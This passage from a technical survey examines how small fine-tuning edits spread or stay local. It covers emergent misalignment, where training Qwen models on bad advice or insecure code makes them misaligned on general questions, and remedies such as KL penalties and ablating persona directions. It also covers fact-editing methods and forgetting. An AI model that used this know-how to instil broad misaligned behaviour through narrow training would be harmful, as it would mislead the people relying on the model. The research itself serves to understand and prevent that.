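with λ set to 0.1. They trained rank-32 LoRA edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 bad answers in each of four fields. They computed the penalty on these same examples, so it also discouraged the narrow behaviour.

Another method mixed in 5% more examples, all good answers on general topics. Each was chosen because misaligned models gave it a much lower probability than the original model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the field used in training.

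| Training data | Questions | Ordinary training | KL penalty | Added good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | General | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Medical | Same field | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Legal | General | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Legal | Same field | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Security | General | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Security | Same field | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| Code | General | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
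| Code | Same field | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |

The KL penalty removed most of the spread but also weakened the narrow behaviour. The added answers removed even more of the spread and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. These are single runs, but the pattern is the same in all four fields. Every edit had the same number of parameters, so a rank-32 LoRA can represent something close to the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

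Kaczér and colleagues report that, in Soligo and colleagues' experiments, misalignment spread again after a little more training without the KL penalty. This fits the claim that the narrow solution is less stable. The penalty can also block harmless learning. On algebra problems where the usual symbols had swapped meanings, models scored 30% to 38% after ordinary training but 1% or less after training with the penalty.

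Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without changing the data or adding a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, then looked for runs that fitted the training data at least as well as another run but behaved better on general questions. They found no meaningful differences. But changing the schedule is a mild intervention, so a narrow solution could exist that none of these runs reached.

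### Does a higher rank reduce the spread?

If a small edit lacks the capacity for the narrow solution, raising its rank should reduce the spread. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, using Qwen2.5-32B and the original insecure code. At each rank, they sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code. Some models often replied with code, so the last column counts only coherent answers in ordinary prose.

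| Edit | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 1.6% or less |

The smallest edit, at rank 1, spread bad behaviour the most. The differences between neighbouring ranks may partly be noise, because rank 32 averaged only 3.4% in the main comparison with full fine-tuning. But the drop from rank 1 to full fine-tuning is much larger.

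Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank edit can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses an existing "misaligned persona" direction that happens to help. This may be because a rank-1 edit can change each matrix's output along only one direction. Lack of storage probably isn't the reason, since even a rank-1 LoRA on a much smaller model can have millions of parameters.

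To test their explanation, they measured how the training loss changes as the activations move along the persona direction. Before training, the slope was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so moving towards the persona helped the model predict the insecure answers. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, so moving further no longer helped. But this isn't enough to explain why the misalignment spreads, because the initial slope for secure code was also negative, at −0.37, and training on secure code didn't cause misalignment.

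They also measured the cosine of the angle between the average change in activations and the persona direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. It fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64, and was −0.10 for full fine-tuning. This means full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the persona, which LoRA didn't do at any rank they tested.

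In the smaller versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the misalignment rate stayed at about 2% or below at every rank and didn't peak at rank 1.

It didn't hold for other training data either. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. Even insecure code can spread bad behaviour under full fine-tuning in some models. According to Drake and Eberstadt, this is how Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o.

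Drake and Eberstadt propose that bad medical advice is already close to general misbehaviour in the model's representations, while insecure code is further away. If so, only the effect of training on insecure code would depend on the size of the edit. Their direct measure of this distance was a weak predictor. A measure based on the loss slope after full fine-tuning ranked four training sets correctly, but random guessing would do so one time in 24, and most of the results came from single runs.

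Another of their experiments complicates the argument about norms. If the general solution always needs a smaller change to the weights, penalising the size of the change should make the model more likely to learn that solution. They added such a penalty to full fine-tuning on insecure code. As they increased the penalty, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, but general misalignment never rose much above 1%. The model learned less of the task and didn't switch to the general solution. They tried this only on insecure code, so the argument could still be right for bad advice.

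The spread from bad medical advice also involved more than a few directions. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions in each weight change from full fine-tuning, and general misalignment rose steadily as they kept more, up to rank 256.

### Which directions are open to training

In the toy calculation, an edit that can train only a must be general, while one that can train only b must be narrow. Both edits train a single parameter, so the difference comes entirely from which parameter it is.

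Casademunt and colleagues used this idea in 2025 in a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They first look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove these directions from each activation h:

h′ = h − VVᵀh,

where the columns of V are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Training then has to fit the examples without using them. After training, the researchers stop removing the directions and test the edited model as usual. The number of trainable parameters stays the same throughout.

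Drake and Eberstadt report that this reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For the Qwen result, they found the directions using principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data vary most.

Drake and Eberstadt tried removing only the persona direction, using a rank-32 LoRA trained on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. Removing the persona direction therefore cut misalignment in prose answers by more than half and kept most of the insecure coding, although this was a single run.

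Nadaf found a larger effect by removing a set of persona directions. To find them, he gave the frozen model identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the speaker described in the instructions. Removing these directions while training on bad advice lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 27.5%.

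The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, so this doesn't show that it found a narrow solution. The random directions may have carried less of the model's normal activity, so removing them may have been a milder change. When Nadaf instead stopped the weight updates from writing along the persona directions, the misalignment rate hardly moved, at 26.6% against 26.7%. That experiment trained fewer types of matrix, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, blocking a direction in the weights may not stop the model from using it in its activations.

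Adding or subtracting a persona vector during training works differently from removing its direction. Suppose the model can fit the bad answers by moving a distance c along the persona direction. If researchers add a vector of length s in this direction, the weights have to supply only c − s, so the model has a smaller shift once the researchers take the vector away. If they subtract the vector during training instead, the weights have to supply c + s, and the final shift is larger.

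Experiments support this. When Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" vector while training on bad medical advice, general misalignment fell from 19.8% to 0.2%. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona vector during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and general misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs. Subtracting the vector after training usually lowers misalignment instead, as it did with the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o.

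Adding the vector can also prevent useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues added it while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. Accuracy stayed at 66% with a weak vector and fell to 38% with a strong one, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 91%.

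## Does a small edit to one fact leave other facts alone?

A single small edit to a fact can leave most other facts unchanged, but its small size isn't the reason. Rank-1 edits that insert the same false facts equally well range from almost harmless to very damaging, depending on where they act and how their formula or training limits their effect on other inputs. Other facts become less protected as edits accumulate, and in some tests this protection fails completely within a few thousand edits.

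Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). If an edit changes the object to Paris, the model should output Paris for any phrasing of the question and, by implication, place the Space Needle in France. It should still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. Because we know in advance which answers should change, unwanted spread is easier to measure here than in emergent misalignment.

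### How ROME calculates an edit

The MLP matrix W that ROME changes is the one that Llama models call the down matrix. ROME treats it as a store of facts, although a successful edit doesn't prove that the model kept the fact there. The input k that represents a subject is its key, and the output Wk is its value. The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The model reads the subject's name after several random openings, and ROME averages the inputs to W at the last token of the name. The result is k\*.
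2. Train the value. Gradient descent looks for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty on the prompt "Space Needle is a" discourages other changes to how the model describes the subject.
3. Calculate the update Δ. The new matrix must return v\* for k\* and change the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. If W is already the best least-squares fit to these pairs, then WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Requiring that (W + Δ)k\* = v\* adds one term to this equation:

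(W + Δ)KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ,

where Λ is a column of unknown numbers. Subtracting the first equation and writing C for KKᵀ leaves ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, so

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

ROME's update is a column times a row, so it has rank 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the column and row would contain 18,432 numbers, and training sets only the 4,096 in v\*. The 14,336 in the row come from the key and from C, which ROME estimates once from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. For the Llama matrix, C would contain about 103 million different numbers, so the small edit relies on a lot of information about other inputs.

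The formula also gives the effect on any other key k. Its output moves by the vector v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose each key has only two numbers. The first is large for many subjects and the second is usually small, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited subject has the key (1, 1), and an unrelated subject has the key (1, 0). The unrelated subject gets only 1% of the shift. If we leave out C and use k\* itself as the row, it gets 50%. Both updates have rank 1 and the same number of parameters, but the update that uses C gives little weight to the feature that many subjects share.

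The protection is weaker for similar subjects. A subject with the key (0, 1) would get 99% of the shift, because it shares the feature the edit relies on.

### The same rank with very different side effects

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tests edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. One record changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes prompts about neighbouring facts, such as the location of other institutions in Ankara, and rephrased versions of the false statement. A neighbouring fact counts as intact if the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

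The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records, with a separate edit for each. KE and MEND use a second network, trained here on CounterFact, to predict the weight changes.

| Edit | Form | New fact | Rephrased | Neighbours intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | Rank 1, calculated | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| KE | Rank 1, predicted | 99.9% | 95.8% | 6.9% |
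| MEND | Rank 1, predicted | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuning | One whole matrix | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | One whole matrix | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

ROME, KE and MEND all make rank-1 changes and insert nearly every fact, but KE and MEND spoil almost all the neighbouring facts. MEND's edits have more parameters than ROME's because they change several layers, but the number of parameters can't explain the last row. There, fine-tuning could change about 10 million weights and still left 70.3% of neighbours intact, because no weight could move more than 0.0005 from its original value. This limit also made the edit less useful, since fewer than half of the rephrased prompts worked. The two fine-tuning runs used different layers, which may account for some of the gap between them.

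### Facts that should change too

An edit can also be too local. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its list of Paris landmarks should include the Space Needle. But a request for that list gives the matrix a key for Paris, and ROME's formula is designed to limit changes to the output for keys other than the Space Needle's. As the ROME paper notes, a statement and its reverse therefore need separate edits.

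*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced *RippleEdits*, a benchmark for the changes to related facts that an edit implies. The paper found that prominent editing methods often fail to make these changes.

Editing one fact can change related facts in ways that follow from the edit. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby. Other changes were unwanted. When the edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Tests on neighbouring subjects would miss this error because it concerns the edited subject.

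### MEMIT and thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert many together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of M₁ the values they should return, the update to one matrix is

Δ = (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ in MEMIT serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is scaled by a constant that sets how strongly the formula protects old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of the same objective, which is to preserve old pairs and memorise new ones. ROME requires the new pair to be exact, while MEMIT allows small errors in both old and new pairs.

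MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first trains a vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. The update to layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each matrix therefore needs a smaller change than if MEMIT edited only one layer.

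ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits but deteriorated from 32. The table shows results for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J.

| Method | New facts | Rephrased | Neighbours intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| ROME, one after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

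Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge would score about 50% on all three. ROME's scores are what we would expect from such a model. MEND kept neighbouring facts intact only because it had almost no effect, so locality scores mean little without a measure of whether the edit worked.

ROME and MEMIT both train one vector of 4,096 numbers for each fact in GPT-J, but MEMIT's total update is larger because it changes six matrices and ROME changes only one. The rank of MEMIT's update to each matrix can be as high as the number of new facts, and with 10,000 facts it can reach the maximum of 4,096. Despite its size, this update left far more neighbouring facts intact than ROME's 10,000 small edits did.

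MEMIT's advantage shrinks if the facts are edited one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this on GPT-J with 2,000 facts. MEMIT forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but the model's answers about neighbouring facts still got steadily worse.

### How AlphaEdit protects old facts

MEMIT balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent any effect on the old ones. For example, suppose each key has three numbers, and the third is zero for every fact we want to preserve. An update that uses only the third number can't affect those facts, however large it is.

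To find such directions in a real model, Fang and colleagues collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀. They calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues, which measure how much the keys use each direction. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 and build a matrix P that removes everything else. The method then minimises

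‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ. Since PK₀ is close to zero, adding ΔP to W barely changes the output for any preserved key.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had inserted 98.9% of the facts and scored 67.9% on neighbouring facts. MEMIT scored 65.7% and 51.6% on the same two measures. The projection adds no trainable parameters, so the improvement must come from restricting the update. But AlphaEdit still did a lot of damage, since the unedited model scored 89.5% on neighbouring facts. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate even for those because the cut-off isn't zero.

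### Why room runs out

We can estimate how many facts fit by counting constraints. An update to the Llama matrix has 4,096 rows of 14,336 numbers, and each row produces one output. Keeping all the outputs for one key unchanged puts one condition on every row. If the preserved keys point in s independent directions, each row has 14,336 − s free numbers left. Each new fact with its own key uses one of these. If s were 10,000, at most 4,336 new facts would fit exactly.

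In practice, 100,000 different keys could easily use all 14,336 directions, so AlphaEdit has to treat rarely used directions as free.

Edits can start to disturb other facts well before the free directions run out. If only a tenth of a new key's length lies in the free directions, the update has to be ten times as strong to produce the same output. This causes a much larger unwanted shift for any other key that has even a small component in those directions.

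Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the scores for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of new facts inserted, followed by the percentage of neighbouring facts left intact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
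| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

All four models had fallen to about chance level by 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions by then. This fits the counting argument, but GPT-J's recovery doesn't, because adding edits can't free up directions. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an error in the evaluation.

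The edits also weakened the models' general abilities. Llama-3-8B's score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After only 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, although they gave the new facts higher probabilities. A fault in the published code caused some of the incoherence, but fixing it restored coherent text only in the unedited models.

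How well the method works also depends on the model's design. On Gemma-2-2B, the edit succeeded for only 45.3% of the new facts. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a step after the MLP that rescales its output, which prevents the calculated update from producing the intended change.

### Tests closer to real use

The high success rates for single edits also depend on easy tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers to questions. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate over six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. One method that almost never worked pulls this average down, but ROME reached only 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

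To find the cause, the researchers changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The table shows the results for ROME and FT-M, a fine-tuning method.

| Change to the test | ROME | FT-M |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Add instructions to the prompt | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Make the model build on its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 75.1% |
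| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% |

The usual test supplies the correct earlier tokens as the model answers, so one mistake can't lead to another. It also cuts the answer off at the correct length. When the researchers removed this cut-off, edited models often repeated the answer or contradicted it. One model correctly wrote "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

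Single edits had little effect on answers to unrelated questions, but damage appeared when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. When they edited Llama-3-8B this way with a corrected version of ROME, the model got 0.1% of the new facts right and answered none of the unrelated questions correctly. With GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, the model's answers to unrelated questions didn't change, but it got only 2.2% of the new facts right.

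### Was fine-tuning unfairly dismissed?

Fine-tuning looks poor in many of these comparisons, but *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) had already found that a slightly modified version could match or beat specialised methods when inserting many facts. One modification was to train only on the tokens of the new answer, not on the prompt.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, identified a problem with the order of training in earlier studies, which trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on and never returned to it. Ordinary fine-tuning makes repeated passes through all the facts. The table compares the two approaches for 1,000 facts on Llama-3-8B. AdaLoRA and RoseLoRA are variants of LoRA, and the last column averages scores on tests of general ability.

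| Method | Order of training | New facts | Rephrased | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | One fact at a time | 75.3 | 67.2 | 28.3 |
| FT-M | Repeated passes | 99.7 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | One fact at a time | 3.8 | 3.3 | 44.8 |
| AdaLoRA | Repeated passes | 90.5 | 69.7 | 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | Repeated passes | 1.0 | 0.7 | 57.4 |

When FT-M trained the model on one fact at a time, the model retained only 51% of the first 200 facts by the end. Making repeated passes over the facts let it retain nearly all of them with the same number of trainable parameters. But someone who receives facts one by one would then have to keep the old ones and train on them again.

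The two LoRA variants preserve general ability better in this table, but they also learn less. RoseLoRA preserves it best and learns almost none of the facts. The comparison also depends on the batch size, which is the number of facts in each training step. These runs used a batch size of one. When Yang and colleagues used larger batches, FT-M overtook AdaLoRA on general ability.

Their final method fine-tunes one chosen part of the model, usually an MLP matrix. They report that it handled 100,000 edits without loss of general ability. This is consistent with the constraint count, because fine-tuning doesn't need an exact output vector for each fact, only one that makes the right answer most probable. Fixing all 4,096 outputs for each of 100,000 facts would set 410 million conditions, and the Llama matrix has only 59 million weights. But if each answer has three tokens of 17 bits, the facts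 contain only about 5 million bits. At two bits per weight, roughly the rate that Tan and colleagues measured for a rank-1 LoRA, the matrix could store over 100 million bits.

By the same estimate, a rank-1 LoRA on all of Llama's layer matrices could just about hold the 100,000 answers, but this doesn't show whether the model would keep its other abilities. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) examines both capacity and side effects by teaching an adapter new question-and-answer pairs and measuring how this affects the rest of the model.

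### Edit size at equal success

The best evidence here on edit size itself comes from another of Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. They inserted 1,000 facts by training all or part of one layer at a time: the whole layer, all the attention matrices, the whole MLP, or only the MLP's up or down matrix. Nearly every choice inserted almost all the facts, which makes their side effects easier to compare.

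Training the whole layer or the whole MLP worked better on rephrased questions, but training only the up or down matrix did less damage to mathematics, general knowledge and translation. Full fine-tuning and edits to several layers did so poorly that the researchers excluded them. These results favour smaller edits for locality, though not for generalisation.

But size doesn't explain the whole pattern. In Llama-3-8B, training the down matrix in one layer preserved general ability better than training the attention matrices, even though the down matrix has more weights (59 million compared with 42 million). The choice of layer also mattered, although every layer has the same number of weights. Later layers usually preserved general ability best, but the best choice for Qwen2.5-7B was the down matrix in layer 6. For Mistral-7B, it was the whole of layer 23.

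## Is the number of parameters the cause, or does something else explain the results?

The number of trainable parameters probably explains only part of the difference between small and large edits. Even with that number fixed, forgetting varies widely and closely follows how far the edit moves the model's output probabilities. Size may have its effect by changing that distance, because lower-rank edits tend to move the model less. The training data, learning rate and scaling also matter at a fixed size. No published experiment seems to have varied size while holding everything else constant.

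### How far the output probabilities move

Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before the edit, so it is a failure of locality. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for reinforcement learning, and they compared the best trade-offs each method reached. At equal performance on the new task, SFT damaged older skills more than reinforcement learning did, and the difference was largest for mathematics.

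Hundreds of such runs would take too much compute with language models, so the researchers also built a toy version with a network of about 536,000 weights. They pretrained it on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network had to name a digit, but any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different sets of answers were equally good.

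Suppose the pretrained network sees a 4 and gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. It is right 90% of the time. One edit makes it always right by raising each even digit to 0.20. The KL divergence of the edited model from the pretrained one is then log₂(0.20/0.18) = 0.15 bits. Another edit makes it always answer 0, for a divergence of log₂(1/0.18) = 2.5 bits. Both edits score 100%, but the second changes the output distribution much more.

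One version of SFT in the experiment used labels like those in the second edit, with 0 for every even image and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit, so the reward did not favour 0. The researchers also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its pretrained probabilities. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depended more on which answers the network learned than on which algorithm was used to train it.

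The table shows how well several measures of change predicted forgetting in the toy network. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, edited model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
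| Strength of the strongest direction in the weight change | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Length of the change in activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

KL divergence and forgetting both tend to grow during training, which could produce some of this correlation. But weight changes usually grow too, and they predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

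Every run of the toy network could change the same weights, so the number of parameters can't explain any of these differences. Shenfeld and colleagues also repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model had almost five times as many trainable weights as the smallest, but the trade-off between new and old skills stayed the same. They didn't test any small edits, so these results don't rule out an effect of size.

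KL divergence on the new task also misses some kinds of damage. ROME and MEND both insert a false fact almost every time, so they may shift the probabilities for that fact by similar amounts. But in GPT-2 XL, ROME left most neighbouring facts intact, while MEND damaged almost all of them. Nobody seems to have measured the divergences for these edits, but the example suggests that two edits can match on the new task and differ greatly in how they affect other facts.

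### How far the weights move

A simpler explanation is that edits with fewer parameters change the weights less. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a toy attention model in which LoRA slightly changes how tokens influence one another. It reports signs of an abrupt shift from remembering to forgetting as the norm of the change increases, and another as the number of layers increases. On this account, an edit with few parameters could still cause forgetting if its norm were large enough.

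The low R² values for weight changes in the table are evidence against using the norm of a change as a general predictor. Shenfeld and colleagues found large weight changes that caused no forgetting and small ones that did. This makes sense because a change matters only if the model's inputs use the direction in which it acts. AlphaEdit relies on this by confining its updates to directions that the preserved facts barely use. Norms may still be useful for comparing edits that act along the same directions, because a stronger edit then has a proportionally larger effect on a layer's output.

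### Why reinforcement learning changes so few weights

Most of the evidence for very small edits comes from reinforcement learning, which may need only a small change however many weights training is allowed to change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning could change every weight but left 68.5% to 96.0% of them unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

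The researchers then repeated two training runs, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models matched or beat the originals on every test, and all their weights were within 0.0001 of the originals' weights. One scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original. This method doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a small edit, though, because the researchers had to run the full training first to learn which weights to select.

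The edits are also large by other measures. In Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter model, about 1.6 billion weights (23%) changed. A simple code would need over 5 billion bits to record which weights changed, and more to record their new values. By comparison, TinyLoRA's smallest edit in the main GSM8K experiment took 208 bits. In the four models checked, the weight changes from reinforcement learning had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so they don't look like a rank-1 LoRA. But even tiny rounding errors can give a matrix full rank, so this doesn't show that the useful part of the change needs many directions.

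Rounding also explains many of the unchanged weights. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If training changes a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001, the result rounds back to 0.02. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit weights, performance was the same, but every weight changed. The unchanged weights therefore show that most changes were very small, not that the model needed only a few weights to change.

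Rounding can't fully explain the difference from SFT, since the SFT models used the same format and most of their weights did change. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that reinforcement learning usually trains on answers close to those the model would write anyway. The table shows some of their evidence. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model to prefer the better of two given answers.

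| Training | Answers close to the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| SFT on its own correct answers, in repeated rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| SFT on other answers | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, after SFT on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, without that earlier SFT | No | 7.7% |

These are different models, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. In a more direct test, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made little difference to the share of weights that stayed the same (69.8% with the penalty, 68.8% without it).

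Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about forgetting. On the chemistry questions, they trained a model only on its own correct answers. It changed about as little as it did under GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. GRPO's advantage therefore came from training on the model's own answers rather than from learning from mistakes.

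This may also explain why SFT with TinyLoRA performed poorly. The supplied answers may have required a larger change to the model than its own correct answers would have. Training the 13-number edit by SFT on the model's own correct answers would test this.

### Does LoRA reduce forgetting?

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, both with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and with full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions and answers, the average was 50.9% for rank 64 and 41.4% for full fine-tuning.

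The lower LoRA ranks also learned less. After four passes through the programming data, the model solved 35.8% of new problems at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight passes. An edit that changes little will cause little forgetting, so it is fairer to compare methods that learned equally well. Rank 256 reached 49.8% with less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but at that rank, a LoRA for a model this size has hundreds of millions of parameters.

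In mathematics, however, full fine-tuning learned much more than LoRA and forgot only slightly more. After training on billions of tokens from mathematical web pages, it scored 29.3% on GSM8K, while the best LoRA model scored 20.3%. Their scores on older skills were nearly the same, at 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 61.6% for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for programming and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

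In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-Base on six classification tasks using each method. All the edited models reached about the same accuracy on these tasks. They then tested how well each model still predicted missing words in a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA for all six tasks, so LoRA's advantage here didn't come from learning the tasks less well.

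But LoRA can also cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. *Least but not Last* (2026) gives forgetting scores of 6.62 for LoRA and 5.30 for full fine-tuning in one set of experiments, and 0.43 and 2.69 in another. In the first set, forgetting also depended on which part of the frozen matrix a LoRA-type edit started from. Starting from the strongest directions gave an accuracy of 93.3% and a forgetting score of 4.55. Starting from weaker directions, about two-thirds of the way down when ranked by strength, gave a similar accuracy of 93.7% and less than half the forgetting, at 2.09.

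### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weights. They split each matrix into its singular vectors, the directions ordered by strength that LoRA-XS also uses, before and after training. They then compared each strong direction y in the edited matrix with every direction xᵢ in the original. They call y an intruder dimension if

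maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, the edited matrix has a strong direction that doesn't resemble any single direction in the original.

This can happen even though the original singular vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all 4,096 singular vectors has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

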